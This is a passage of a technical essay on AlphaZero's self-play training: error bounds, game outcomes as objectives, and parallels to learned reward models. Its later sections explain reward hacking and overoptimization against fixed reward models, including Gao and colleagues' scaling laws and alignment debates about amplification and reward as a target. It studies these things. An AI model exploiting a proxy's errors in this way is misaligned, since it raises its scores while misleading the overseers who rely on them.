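At 25,000 games per round, the two AlphaGo Zero runs lasted about 200 and 1,160 rounds. The AlphaZero runs took much less time, despite the number of games, because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 specialized processors.

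Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the swings and sudden forgetting that earlier research had suggested. After 36 hours of training, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

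AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in training. Ladders are capturing sequences that can run right across a Go board, and human beginners learn them early, but the program learned them only after it had mastered ideas that people find harder. A program's rating can therefore rise smoothly while gaps remain in what it has learned.

In the larger run, the network also learned much of the search's skill. With a single pass per move and no lookahead, the final network reached 3,055 Elo, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using tree search and 176 graphics processors.

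AlphaGo Zero saved a candidate network every 1,000 training steps and tested it against the current best. A candidate needed a 55% score to take over self-play, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. If ratings simply added up, 59 promotions at that minimum would raise the rating from 3,144 to the 5,185 that AlphaGo Zero reached with search. The 40-day run had 3.1 million training steps, enough for about 3,100 candidates, so the average gain between candidates could be very small.

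The test mostly delayed such gains. A network that is really 20 points stronger than the current best passes only about one time in five, but training continues after a failure, and a later, stronger candidate can pass.

AlphaZero dropped the test and always used its latest network to generate games. It then beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 Elo points. So gains can accumulate without the test. The match does not show that removing the test helped, because AlphaZero had also trained on about four times as many games and processed twice as many positions per training step.

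### Worst-case bounds

AlphaGo Zero only approximates policy iteration, so every round uses value estimates that contain some error. Small errors could accumulate as easily as gains.

Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, derived a limit on the damage. In a Markov game, the best continuation depends only on the current position, as it does in chess if the position includes castling rights and repetitions. Let ε be the error in the value estimates, ε′ the error in choosing the best moves given those estimates, and γ the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward loses value for each move it lies in the future. The resulting policy then falls short of perfect play by at most

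2γε/(1 − γ)² + ε′/(1 − γ)²

If γ = 0.99, which gives weight to roughly the next 100 moves, the value estimates are off by at most 0.01, and the choice of moves adds no further error, then the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 198. Values in these games lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can fall short of the best one by more than 2, and the bound holds even for a policy that loses every game.

This number is so large because of the squared term. A program with errors of 0.01 can prefer a move it overrates by 0.01 to a better one it underrates by 0.01, and give up as much as 0.02. Mistakes like this at every move of a game can add up to 1.98. Errors can then pass from one round's estimates into the next, which multiplies the total by another factor of 100. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would require value estimates accurate to about 0.000005. AlphaZero doesn't discount future results,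 which corresponds to γ = 1, where the bound is infinite.

Other theoretical work only partly improves on this. In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2016), Pérolat, Piot and colleagues obtained better bounds for strategies that can play the same position differently at different times. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) gives bounds that fall to zero when the learned function can represent the values exactly, and questions whether the 2015 bounds apply to one common way of fitting values.

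Lagoudakis and Parr (2002), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, had already pointed out that nobody can calculate their bound for a particular program in a large game. The bound depends on the residual, the largest change that one further step of lookahead would make to any position's value, and finding it would require checking every position. They also proved that the bound is tight, so errors can do that much damage in the worst case.

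AlphaZero's success does not contradict any of this, because a worst-case bound doesn't measure typical errors. Silver and colleagues suggest that typical errors do less harm in AlphaZero partly because its search averages the network's estimates over many positions, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Traditional chess search instead scores a position by the single line that looks best, and that line may look best because its estimate has the largest error. Averaging helps much less if the network makes the same mistake in all the positions.

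### Conditions for reaching perfect play

Other theorists have studied what the search and the network must do for errors to shrink. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) started with the search, in problems with a single decision-maker. They found that the standard 2006 proof that such a search converges on the right values was incomplete, because it relied on results inside the tree settling down faster than they generally do.

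They repaired the proof for a search with a larger exploration bonus, which grows with a power of the number of simulations, n, instead of with the logarithm of n. AlphaGo Zero's bonus is similar. If the value estimates at the edge of the tree are off by at most ε₀, the error in their search's estimate is at most δε₀ plus a term proportional to 1/√n, where δ is below 1 and depends on the depth of the tree.

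This formula also suggests how progress can stall. Suppose δ is 0.5, the second term is 0.01, and the network learns the search's estimates perfectly. If the initial error is 0.5, the formula guarantees errors of at most 0.26, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.05 after the first four rounds, and this bound eventually levels off at 0.02. At that point, the search removes half of the network's error but adds the same amount back through sampling noise. More rounds don't lower this limit, but four times as many simulations would halve it.

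Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, extended the analysis to two-player games and a general version of AlphaGo Zero's training loop. They proved that the value estimates and the policy approach perfect play if three conditions hold:

- For any position, the search's estimates are on average closer to the correct ones than the network's are, by at least a fixed factor.
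- If the training positions represent the whole game well enough, the network's error across all positions is at most a fixed multiple of the error in its training targets.
- The program visits such a representative set of positions within a limited time.

Under these conditions, the error after L rounds is at most its starting value times ρ^L, where ρ is a number below 1. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the error by a factor of about 1,000.

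The first two conditions have to work together, because the search must remove more error than the learning step puts back. Shah and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple learner that estimates a position's value from the most similar training positions, which in their analysis can make the error four times as large as in the training targets. If the search only halves the error, the guarantee allows it to end up twice as large after training as it was before the search. To guarantee that the error halves overall, the search has to cut it to an eighth. The theorem thus quantifies how much of the search's gain can be lost in distillation while the error still falls.

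The guarantee is stronger than a record of beating earlier versions because it concerns the values under perfect play by both sides, but it is harder to apply to AlphaZero. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a full proof of how deep networks generalize seems out of reach for now, so nobody can confirm that AlphaZero's network meets the second condition. The third condition is also doubtful. Their example explores by moving at random, which eventually covers every part of the game, whereas self-play concentrates on positions that the current policy tends to reach. The theorem therefore does not rule out lasting errors in positions that self-play rarely reaches.

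### Diminishing returns

Even when every round reduces the error by the same factor, later rounds require more simulation. In Shah and colleagues' example, positions are points in a d-dimensional space, and the total number of simulated moves grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+4), where ε is the final error. In two dimensions, halving the error therefore takes about 64 times as many moves. Shah and colleagues also prove that, for some games, any method needs at least about 1/ε^(d+2) moves, so halving the error in two dimensions would still take about 16 times as many.

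If each of the 361 points on a Go board counted as a dimension, these figures would imply that halving the error multiplies the work required by 2^365, or nearly 10^110, which would make Go impossible to learn in practice. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level after 21 million games, so its network must be exploiting regularities that the theorem does not assume. For example, a capture works much the same way in one corner of the board as in another, and the network's design lets it apply what it learns in one place to the other.

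The AlphaZero runs still show gains slowing down, most clearly in chess. Playing at one second per move, AlphaZero went from random moves to overtaking Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, in its first 300,000 training steps. The remaining 400,000 steps, more than half of the training, added only a small part of the total improvement. In the final match, at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Its lead at one second per move was probably smaller, because AlphaZero benefited more than Stockfish from extra thinking time.

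In shogi, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Elmo after 110,000 steps and finished with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, a lead of about 400 Elo points. Its lead in chess was smaller, partly because of the game itself. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress Elo differences between strong chess players, and many experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. A program can become considerably more accurate but gain very few points against an opponent that already draws most of its games.

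## The result of a game as an objective

Repeated rounds of search can entrench a bad move as firmly as a good one, so the training loop needs a correction from outside the search, which the result of the game provides. Calling this result exact makes two separate claims: that a program computes the winner from the final position without error, and that winning under the rules is all the designers want. The trainer who gave points for captured pieces counted them correctly, but the points did not measure what the trainer wanted.

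Chess games are easy to score correctly. Leaving aside tampering with the recorded result, a checkmate is a valid win however hard a program has optimized for it. The claim about what the designers want needs more argument.

### Why winning can be the whole goal

*Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits's description of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Success in a game means reaching the target within the restrictions. Basketball players try to put a ball through a hoop, but someone who did it after hours with a ladder would not have won anything.

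Nguyen also describes friends opening a new board game and reading that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. They care about green tokens only during the game. The rules make collecting the most tokens the goal, so there is no deeper goal that the count could misrepresent while they play.

That settles the goal inside the game, but people can have other reasons for playing. Nguyen played racquetball with his spouse for health and enjoyment, and says it would make sense to refuse free lessons that would leave them unevenly matched. He calls this striving play, in which a player adopts an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. An achievement player wants the win itself or something that follows from it, such as prize money.

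DeepMind wanted the strongest possible player and judged it by matches, so winning was very nearly its whole goal. For a company building a chess tutor, the same exact result would be a proxy, because the company wants its customers to learn and to come back.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) examines what happens when people adopt a simple score in ordinary life. Nguyen describes two friends of a relative who wore Fitbits, which count steps, on a long European holiday. They turned down the opera because it offered too few steps and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily target. Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when someone with rich or still unformed values meets a simplified version of them, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their situation. A perfectly accurate step counter would not have helped the two friends, because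 they were giving up things that a step count does not measure.

Nguyen does not object to using such a score if people keep checking whether it serves their purpose. A person can aim for more steps, ask after a few months whether they feel healthier, and drop the target if they don't. AlphaZero's training loop has no such check, so the people running it have to do the checking. In Go and chess they have few problems to find, since they wanted a program that wins more games. In the cases below, they did have to make a choice.

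### Scoring an unfinished Go board

In Go, a player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player receives compensation, called komi, which is typically 7.5 points. Human players usually stop playing while the board is still ambiguous. If a lone white stone inside Black's area cannot survive, for example, both players agree that it is dead and remove it.

A program that starts with random moves cannot reliably make such agreements, and many of its early games end with the borders still open. Silver and colleagues note that human scoring methods are not well defined for these positions, so they trained AlphaGo Zero under Tromp-Taylor rules, which require no agreement. Every stone left on the board counts for its owner, and an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones.

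The difference can be large. Suppose Black surrounds 20 connected points and White has one dead stone among them. Under human scoring, Black gets all 20 points. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, White gets one point for the stone, and the other 19 count for neither player because they connect to both colours. Black has to capture the stone to get all 20 points. Black loses no points by doing this if White passes each time, because stones that Black places inside its own area still count as Black's.

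DeepMind thus obtained correct scoring by changing what counted as a win. It scored all its tournament and evaluation games by Chinese rules, so AlphaGo Zero was trained on one definition of winning and judged on another. The two definitions normally agree once the players have closed the borders and captured the dead stones. They can disagree when a player passes too early, and a later attack on a Go program won games by exploiting this disagreement. AlphaGo Zero's success in the evaluation games suggests that changing the definition for training did little harm to its strength.

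AlphaGo Zero's games also had a limit of 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board. If a game reached the limit, the software scored the board position at that point. This is another convention that makes a result computable but has little to do with what Go players value.

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by the same kind of loop, uses a slightly different rule again. Its players don't have to capture stones inside territory that an algorithm can prove would stay safe even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). KataGo also varies komi and the rules on repetition and suicide (moves that remove the player's own stones) from game to game, and one network learns to play under all of them. The same final board can therefore have different winners in different training games, each correct under that game's rules.

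### Winning and winning by more

AlphaGo Zero received +1 for any win and −1 for any loss, whatever the margin. Suppose one move wins by half a point 98% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while a second move wins by 20.5 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 20.5. A program that maximizes the average result should choose the first move, because its average is 0.96 and the second move's is 0.80. A program that maximizes the average margin should choose the second move, which averages 16.4 points compared with about 0.5 for the first.

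A program may also give away points for no benefit. When every reasonable move wins, the moves all have values close to +1, and the search has almost no basis for choosing between them. Wu notes that if the values are equal, the search distributes its simulations roughly in proportion to the network's move probabilities. A move that loses ten points can then get as many simulations as one that keeps them.

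Go programs based on tree search already had a reputation for giving up territory when ahead and taking big risks when behind. There is little published evidence that AlphaGo Zero did the same. Silver and colleagues describe a self-play game from 70 hours into training that ended in a half-point win, the smallest margin possible, but two evenly matched players could produce that score without either giving up territory.

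Clearer evidence comes from chess. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero on chess variants, including one where players can capture their own pieces. About 1% of these self-captures removed the player's own queen, mostly unnecessarily, in positions that were already won. AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly, so losing a queen made no difference if it still won.

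Whether this is a fault depends on how people use the program. It makes no difference to the outcome of a match, and Wu points out that strong players in many strategy games also prefer simple moves when winning and complicated ones when losing. But someone using the program to analyse a game wants to know which move is worth more points. In a handicap game, where the weaker side starts with extra stones, a program that evaluates only who will win may rate nearly every move as equally losing.

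KataGo therefore adds a term for the score. If x is the final margin, its search maximizes the average of

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search. The arctangent levels off at large margins, which limits the reward for chasing an unlikely landslide. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that.

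On a full-size board with c = 0.4, finishing 19 points above the expected margin adds 0.2 to the utility, and the next 19 points add only about 0.08. Raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points also adds 0.2, because a win and a loss differ by 2. So KataGo can accept a noticeably lower chance of winning in exchange for a better expected score.

The rules of Go don't determine that exchange rate. Software can compute the winner and the margin correctly, but Wu had to decide how to weigh one against the other. KataGo still became superhuman. At 1,600 simulations per move, it won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. None of Wu's comparison runs removed only the score term, so they don't show whether that term made KataGo stronger or weaker.

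Draws require a similar decision. AlphaGo Zero maximizes its probability of winning, but chess and shogi have draws, so AlphaZero maximizes the average outcome, with a draw counted as 0. A guaranteed draw is then worth as much as an even gamble between winning and losing. This matches the usual tournament scoring, which gives half a point for a draw. But a player who must win the last round to take the title should prefer the gamble, even though the rules of chess are the same.

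### Games that end by resignation

To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned some games when the search's value estimate fell below a threshold. The software recorded a loss for the side that resigned, so in those games an estimate replaced the exact outcome.

Resigning could make a mistake self-confirming. Suppose the network wrongly rates a type of position as hopeless. The program resigns whenever it reaches such a position, every such game goes into the training data as a loss, and training on those losses reinforces the wrong rating. No game continues long enough to show that the position was defensible.

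DeepMind guarded against this by disabling resignation in 10% of self-play games, so about 2,500 of the 25,000 games in a round continued to the end regardless of the estimate. DeepMind used these games to measure how often a side that would have resigned went on to win. The software then adjusted the threshold to keep the share of resigned games with the wrong winner below 5%.

The check uses the program's own play, so it can miss some errors. If a position has a saving move that neither side can find, playing the game out still ends in a loss, and the resignation looks justified. The 5% limit therefore applies to games this version of the program would have won, which may be fewer than a perfect player would have won.

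KataGo plays its games to completion, which Wu says gives "cleaner and less biased training targets" for only slightly more computation. Once one side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five consecutive turns, KataGo searches less on each move and keeps fewer positions for training, as few as about a tenth. This saves much of the computation that resignation would save, and every recorded winner still comes from a finished game.

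### What one result leaves out

Even a correct result is weak evidence of the quality of the moves that led to it. Suppose White plays 99 good moves and one blunder, and loses. Training labels all 100 of White's positions −1, including those in which White was winning. The network can correct this only by training on many similar positions from games in which White did not later blunder.

Wu describes the training signal as "only one noisy binary result per entire game". KataGo's main run produced about 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, or roughly 57 positions per result. Each result is also noisy. If White wins 60% of games from a position, the correct average is +0.2, but each game returns either +1 or −1. It takes about 100 games to reduce the average's typical error to 0.1. Most positions in Go never occur 100 times, so the network has to combine results from similar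 positions.

This scarcity makes it hard to decide how long each search should be. Shorter searches produce more games and therefore more results for the value estimates, but the network's move choices improve mainly through longer searches. KataGo runs a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a short one on the rest, and only the fully searched turns become training examples. At the initial settings of 600 and 100 simulations, the average is 225 per move, so the program can play more than twice as many games as with full searches throughout. In Wu's comparison runs, which lasted about two days, training without this technique took about 1.4 times as long to reach a given strength.

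Another remedy is to get more information from the final board. KataGo's network also learns to predict the margin and which player will own each point. The ownership predictions add 361 labels per game on a full-size board. If Black loses because the network misjudged one corner, these labels show that the error was in that corner, which the result alone does not. Training without the ownership and score predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The software reads the ownership and score labels off the finished game, so they need no human judgement either. In chess, a checkmate can't be divided into parts as naturally.

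More results and more labels reduce the noise, but they still describe games between particular players. Silver and colleagues call the winner of a self-play game a sample of the value. That value is the current program's expected result against itself, which can differ from the value under perfect play.

Tomašev and colleagues' figures for ordinary chess illustrate the difference. White scored 54.1% in self-play games at the end of training, 51.8% when the trained program had one second per move, and 50.8% when it had one minute. All these games began from the same position, and the software scored every one correctly. If perfect play leads to a draw, the correct figure is 50%, and all three averages are too high. A million more games at one second per move would make the estimate of White's score at that speed more precise, but would not bring it closer to 50%.

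### Chess with other rules

Tomašev and colleagues wanted to learn how different rules would change chess without waiting decades for people to work out the strategy. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and nine altered versions, with the same settings each time. One version forbids castling, and in another, forcing stalemate wins the game instead of drawing it. In Torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and in Pawn-sideways chess, they can move one square sideways in addition to their usual moves.

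To compare the resulting play, they fitted a simple formula to 10,000 fast games for each version. The formula predicts the result of a game from the difference in the number of each kind of piece, and its weights show roughly how many pawns each piece is worth.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate is a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
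| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The piece values for ordinary chess are close to the traditional 3, 3, 5 and 9, which suggests that the method is sound. In Torpedo chess, pawns reach the far side and promote sooner, so other pieces are worth fewer pawns. In Pawn-sideways chess, AlphaZero often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns, usually a poor trade under ordinary rules.

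When stalemate counted as a win, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate. This figure overstates how much the rule mattered. Stalemate and checkmate had the same value, so AlphaZero often chose stalemate in positions where it could have given checkmate.

The training loop therefore adapts to whatever rules it receives, but the resulting programs may not play every version equally well. Tomašev and colleagues could not formally measure the programs' strength because the new games had no strong opponents to test them against. They thought it reasonable to assume similar strength across versions because the rule changes were small, and they relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper.

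This adaptability does not protect against a mistake in the rules. If a programmer had meant to train ordinary chess but coded stalemate as a win, the loop would have produced a strong player of the wrong game. Its ratings would have risen normally, because the same faulty rule would have scored the test games. The same problem can arise with proof checkers and unit tests, which check only what someone has written into them.

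Tomašev and colleagues also wanted to find versions of chess that people would enjoy, which no game result measures. As indications, they used the share of decisive games and the variety of plausible openings, but the two tended to conflict. Torpedo and No-castling were among the most decisive versions and had the narrowest range of openings. The version in which pawns move only one square at a time had by far the widest range and was among those with the most draws.

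Kramnik assessed the appeal of each version. He found No-castling chess potentially exciting, but thought that banning castling for only the first ten moves led to slower and less attractive play. The version in which stalemate counts as a win was among the four most decisive in AlphaZero's games, but Kramnik considered the rule's overall effect minor. At the first No-castling tournament for human players, in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of the games were decisive.

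## Two learned judges: value networks and reward models

The result of a game is exact, but AlphaZero's search rarely reaches the end of a game, so it looks for moves that its value network rates highly. Similarly, developers of language models often use human judgements to train a reward model that scores outputs, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Both networks are proxies, and hard optimization against either one should find its errors.

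Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They show that leaving some terms out of the true reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, usually doesn't produce such a proxy. A value network is also hackable. If it overrates one kind of position, a program can raise the expected score the network gives it by heading for those positions, and lose more games as a result.

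However, the definition compares two fixed reward functions, while AlphaZero's value network changes throughout training. Whether its errors do lasting damage depends on how quickly finished games correct them.

### An overvalued sacrifice

Suppose White can give up a rook in a chess opening to attack the black king. The value network wrongly rates the resulting position at +0.6 for White. Black can defend, and when the program plays both sides from there, White wins 20% of the games and loses 80%, an average result of −0.6. White also has a quiet move, which the network correctly rates at +0.2. The network initially gives the sacrifice a probability of 10%.

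The simpler update rule from the discussion of accumulating gains multiplies each move's probability by exp(q/λ) each round, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With λ = 0.2, the sacrifice's apparent advantage of 0.4 multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. In one round, its probability rises to 45% and White's average result falls from +0.12 to −0.16.

The table continues the example with a value network that retrains on the results and a fixed reward model that always rates the sacrifice at +0.6. It assumes each retraining closes a quarter of the gap between the network's estimate and the average result. All the numbers are invented.

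| Round | Retrained estimate | Probability of the sacrifice | White's average result | Probability with a fixed judge | White's average result with a fixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +0.60 | 10% | +0.12 | 10% | +0.12 |
| 1 | +0.60 | 45% | −0.16 | 45% | −0.16 |
| 2 | +0.30 | 58% | −0.26 | 86% | −0.49 |
| 3 | +0.08 | 42% | −0.14 | 98% | −0.58 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 14% | +0.09 | 99.7% | −0.60 |
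| 5 | −0.22 | 2% | +0.18 | over 99.9% | −0.60 |

The fixed judge's average score for the program rises from 0.24 to 0.60, while the program's real results get steadily worse. With retraining, the program also gets worse for two rounds, but the games it loses lower the estimate, and by the fifth round the program has almost stopped playing the sacrifice.

The correction also tends to stop early. By the fifth round the estimate is −0.22, still well above the true −0.6, and only 2% of games test it. With so few tests, each round closes less than the assumed quarter of the gap, and the estimate could stay too high for a long time. This does no harm while the quiet move remains the better choice, but it could matter if Black later finds a good answer to that move.

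Errors that underrate a position are harder to correct. If the network rates a good position for White at −0.6, White avoids it, and few games provide evidence that the rating is wrong. Exploration through root noise and random move selection occasionally sends a game there. Self-play also helps because the network overrates the same position for Black, who therefore heads for it when possible. If only a White move leads there, the correction depends entirely on exploration.

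### Capability and alignment in a Go program

Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, separates capability from alignment in Go programs, which people usually rate only on their ability to win. A program is aligned if the best description of what it does is that it tries to win. An aligned program with little capability tries to win but loses to moderately skilled opponents, while a capable but badly aligned program is very good at giving its games some property other than a win. Mennen describes making the second kind by taking a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily and using tree search to reach the positions it rates highly. The queen-farming chess program is also capable but badly aligned, although its ratings are not arbitrary.

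Mennen thinks a system like AlphaGo Zero could behave this way to some extent. If the network overrates some bad positions, the search finds ways to reach them. At the same time, the program detects bias in its estimates for the positions that follow and corrects the original ratings. Mennen concludes that the search stage increases both capability and alignment. Retraining the policy network should reduce both, because the network only approximates what the search found. Since AlphaGo Zero works, the search must add more of each than the retraining loses.

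The argument is convincing for capability, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better with search than without it. But it overstates how much search helps with alignment. The value network does not change during a search. Looking further ahead may show that the estimate for the rook sacrifice conflicts with the estimates for later positions, but all these estimates come from the same network and may share the same mistake.

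The value network gets the outside information when it retrains on finished games. AlphaGo Zero uses one network for both policy and value, so the training step that loses some of the search's skill also corrects the network's value estimates using game results. Mennen's account covers the loss of skill but leaves out this correction.

Mennen wanted to draw a lesson for iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training AI systems safely. A person first uses many calls to a model to answer harder questions than the model could answer alone (amplification), and the model then trains to give those answers directly (distillation). Mennen argues that distillation can lose some alignment as long as the next amplification step restores it, which the human overseer is supposed to ensure. A Go program needs no overseer for this, because every finished game has a winner.

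### Fixed points of an improvement operator

The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and amplification goes back to *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017), published the day after DeepMind announced the program. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contrasts AlphaGo Zero with learners that optimize a reward function, where it is unclear how people could get a reward function that faithfully tracks what they care about. He describes AlphaGo Zero as repeatedly applying a policy-improvement operator, a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. It converges towards a fixed point, a policy that the operator no longer changes.

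The problem of the reward function is harder to avoid than this description suggests. In the update rule above, multiplying by exp(q/λ) leaves a policy unchanged only if all the moves it plays have the same estimated value. A policy that always plays the quiet move meets this condition, and so does one that always plays the losing sacrifice. In the example, the policy moves towards the quiet move if the value network is retrained, and towards the sacrifice if the judge is fixed. Convergence to a fixed point is therefore little evidence of how well a program plays, unless one also knows what keeps its estimates accurate.

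Christiano hopes to find an operator that makes a policy more capable while preserving its alignment. He says that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not qualify. The reason given in the discussion was that tree search maximizes whatever function it receives, and strongly optimizing an imperfect function does not preserve alignment. Christiano's preferred candidate is to let an already nearly aligned policy think for longer, for example by calling it many times to break a question into parts and answer each one.

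AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts, so its search can improve a policy for many moves without reaching the result of an actual game. Christiano's parenthetical description of its amplification step as tree search plus "a rollout to see who wins" is inaccurate on this point.

Another commenter pointed out that in Go "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the learned parts tied to real game outcomes. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied in agreement that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

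Another commenter asked whether amplification is also grounded in reality, since at some point the person has to answer without consulting the model. The respondent agreed that this was true of collecting training data, but not of the simulated reasoning in between. A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play badly or at random, and the result provides information about the position. When a model consults copies of itself about a difficult question, there is no comparable signal of whether the final answer is right.

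This concession limits how far AlphaGo Zero's results apply to other kinds of repeated improvement. They show that search and distillation can reinforce each other for hundreds of rounds when reliable game results keep correcting the estimates, but they are much weaker evidence about a loop in which the model has to correct its estimates using its own judgement.

### Does AlphaZero optimize the result?

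There is a related dispute over what a program like AlphaZero optimizes. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a learner does not automatically come to seek its own reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In 2023 he added a note that the post is about model-free methods, such as REINFORCE, which don't plan ahead with a model of the environment.

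In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) repeats the central point that reward, in the most useful modern methods, is a tool that controls how strongly training updates the network. He also writes that nobody has yet used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize its reward. In the discussion, a critic offered AlphaZero as an exception.

The critic argues that with enough simulations, tree search reaches the end of every continuation, where the rules supply the score and any errors in the learned estimates disappear. On this view, the network stores results so that the search doesn't have to repeat work, and it doesn't give the system a separate goal. The critic also noted that Go programs tend to give up territory when ahead, which a program maximizing its chance of winning might do, but one that valued territory for its own sake would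 not.

Turner replied that AlphaZero trains an evaluator on game results and then searches for positions the evaluator rates highly, so it does not directly optimize the results. Such a system might pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. He accepted that reward would be the target if most of the optimization came from a search that used the reward itself.

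The critic is right about unlimited search, but AlphaGo Zero could not search Go exhaustively, so its choice of move in the middle of a game depends on learned estimates, as Turner says. The critic's better argument is that these estimates come from game results, and that more games correct their errors. This doesn't require exhaustive search, but the games must pass through the positions where the estimates are wrong.

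In ordinary chess, Turner's test can't determine whether AlphaZero is a reward optimizer, because the program receives +1 if and only if it wins. Both sides would also predict that the program will play the rook sacrifice while its estimate is high and stop once enough losses have lowered the estimate. For reward hacking, how quickly losses correct the estimate matters more than which description of the program's goal is right.

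### Optimizing against a fixed reward model

The best-known measurements of what happens without correction come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To find out when a higher score stops meaning a better answer, the researchers needed to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and asking people to judge them all would have cost too much. They instead used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

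The gold model compared pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the results. They then optimized a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved. They did not use the gold scores to optimize the language model.

They optimized in two ways. The first, best-of-n, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This changes the distribution of answers people receive without changing the language model. The KL divergence from the original distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100 answers. The second, reinforcement learning, changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

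Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the answers by d = √KL. The change in the gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes how much the true score initially improves per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

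For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, a KL divergence of 4 gives d = 2, and the true score rises by 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. The gain peaks at 2.5 when the divergence is 25, falls back to 1.6 at 64, and reaches zero at 100. Beyond that point the answers are worse than the original model's, although their proxy score may be higher than ever.

These coefficients keep the numbers easy to follow but make the reward model look better than it is. Reaching a divergence of 25 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With β = 0.25, the peak would come at a divergence of 4, which best-of-n reaches with about 150 answers.

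The curve for reinforcement learning bends more slowly. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting value at about 148. We can't rank the two methods by comparing these figures, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further in KL divergence for a similar improvement.

The curves rise at first, unlike in the chess example, because a useful reward model is right about most of the differences between ordinary answers. Early optimization therefore mainly selects answers that really are better. As these gains run out, more of the remaining increase in the proxy score comes from the reward model's errors. In the chess example, the judge was wrong about the only choice, so the harm began immediately.

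Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. Gao and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, penalizing the language model for moving away from its original policy. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it worked much like stopping the optimization earlier. Expert iteration in games keeps improving for far longer without such a penalty.

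One weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is also a neural network, so the curves show how one network's scores diverge from another's under optimization, and people might disagree with both. The language models of 2022 are also well behind current ones. The problem remains, though, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys it in full.

### What fresh human labels can restore

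Developers can replace a reward model by collecting answers from the optimized language model, asking people to compare them, and training a new reward model on the comparisons. If the language model has learned to exploit an error in the old reward model, many of its answers will show that error, and people can mark them down. Similarly, when AlphaZero overvalues a sacrifice, the games it loses expose the mistake.

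Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. Suppose developers train k reward models one after another and use each for an equal share, d/k, of the total distance. If the distances add up and α and β stay the same, the total gain in the true score is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

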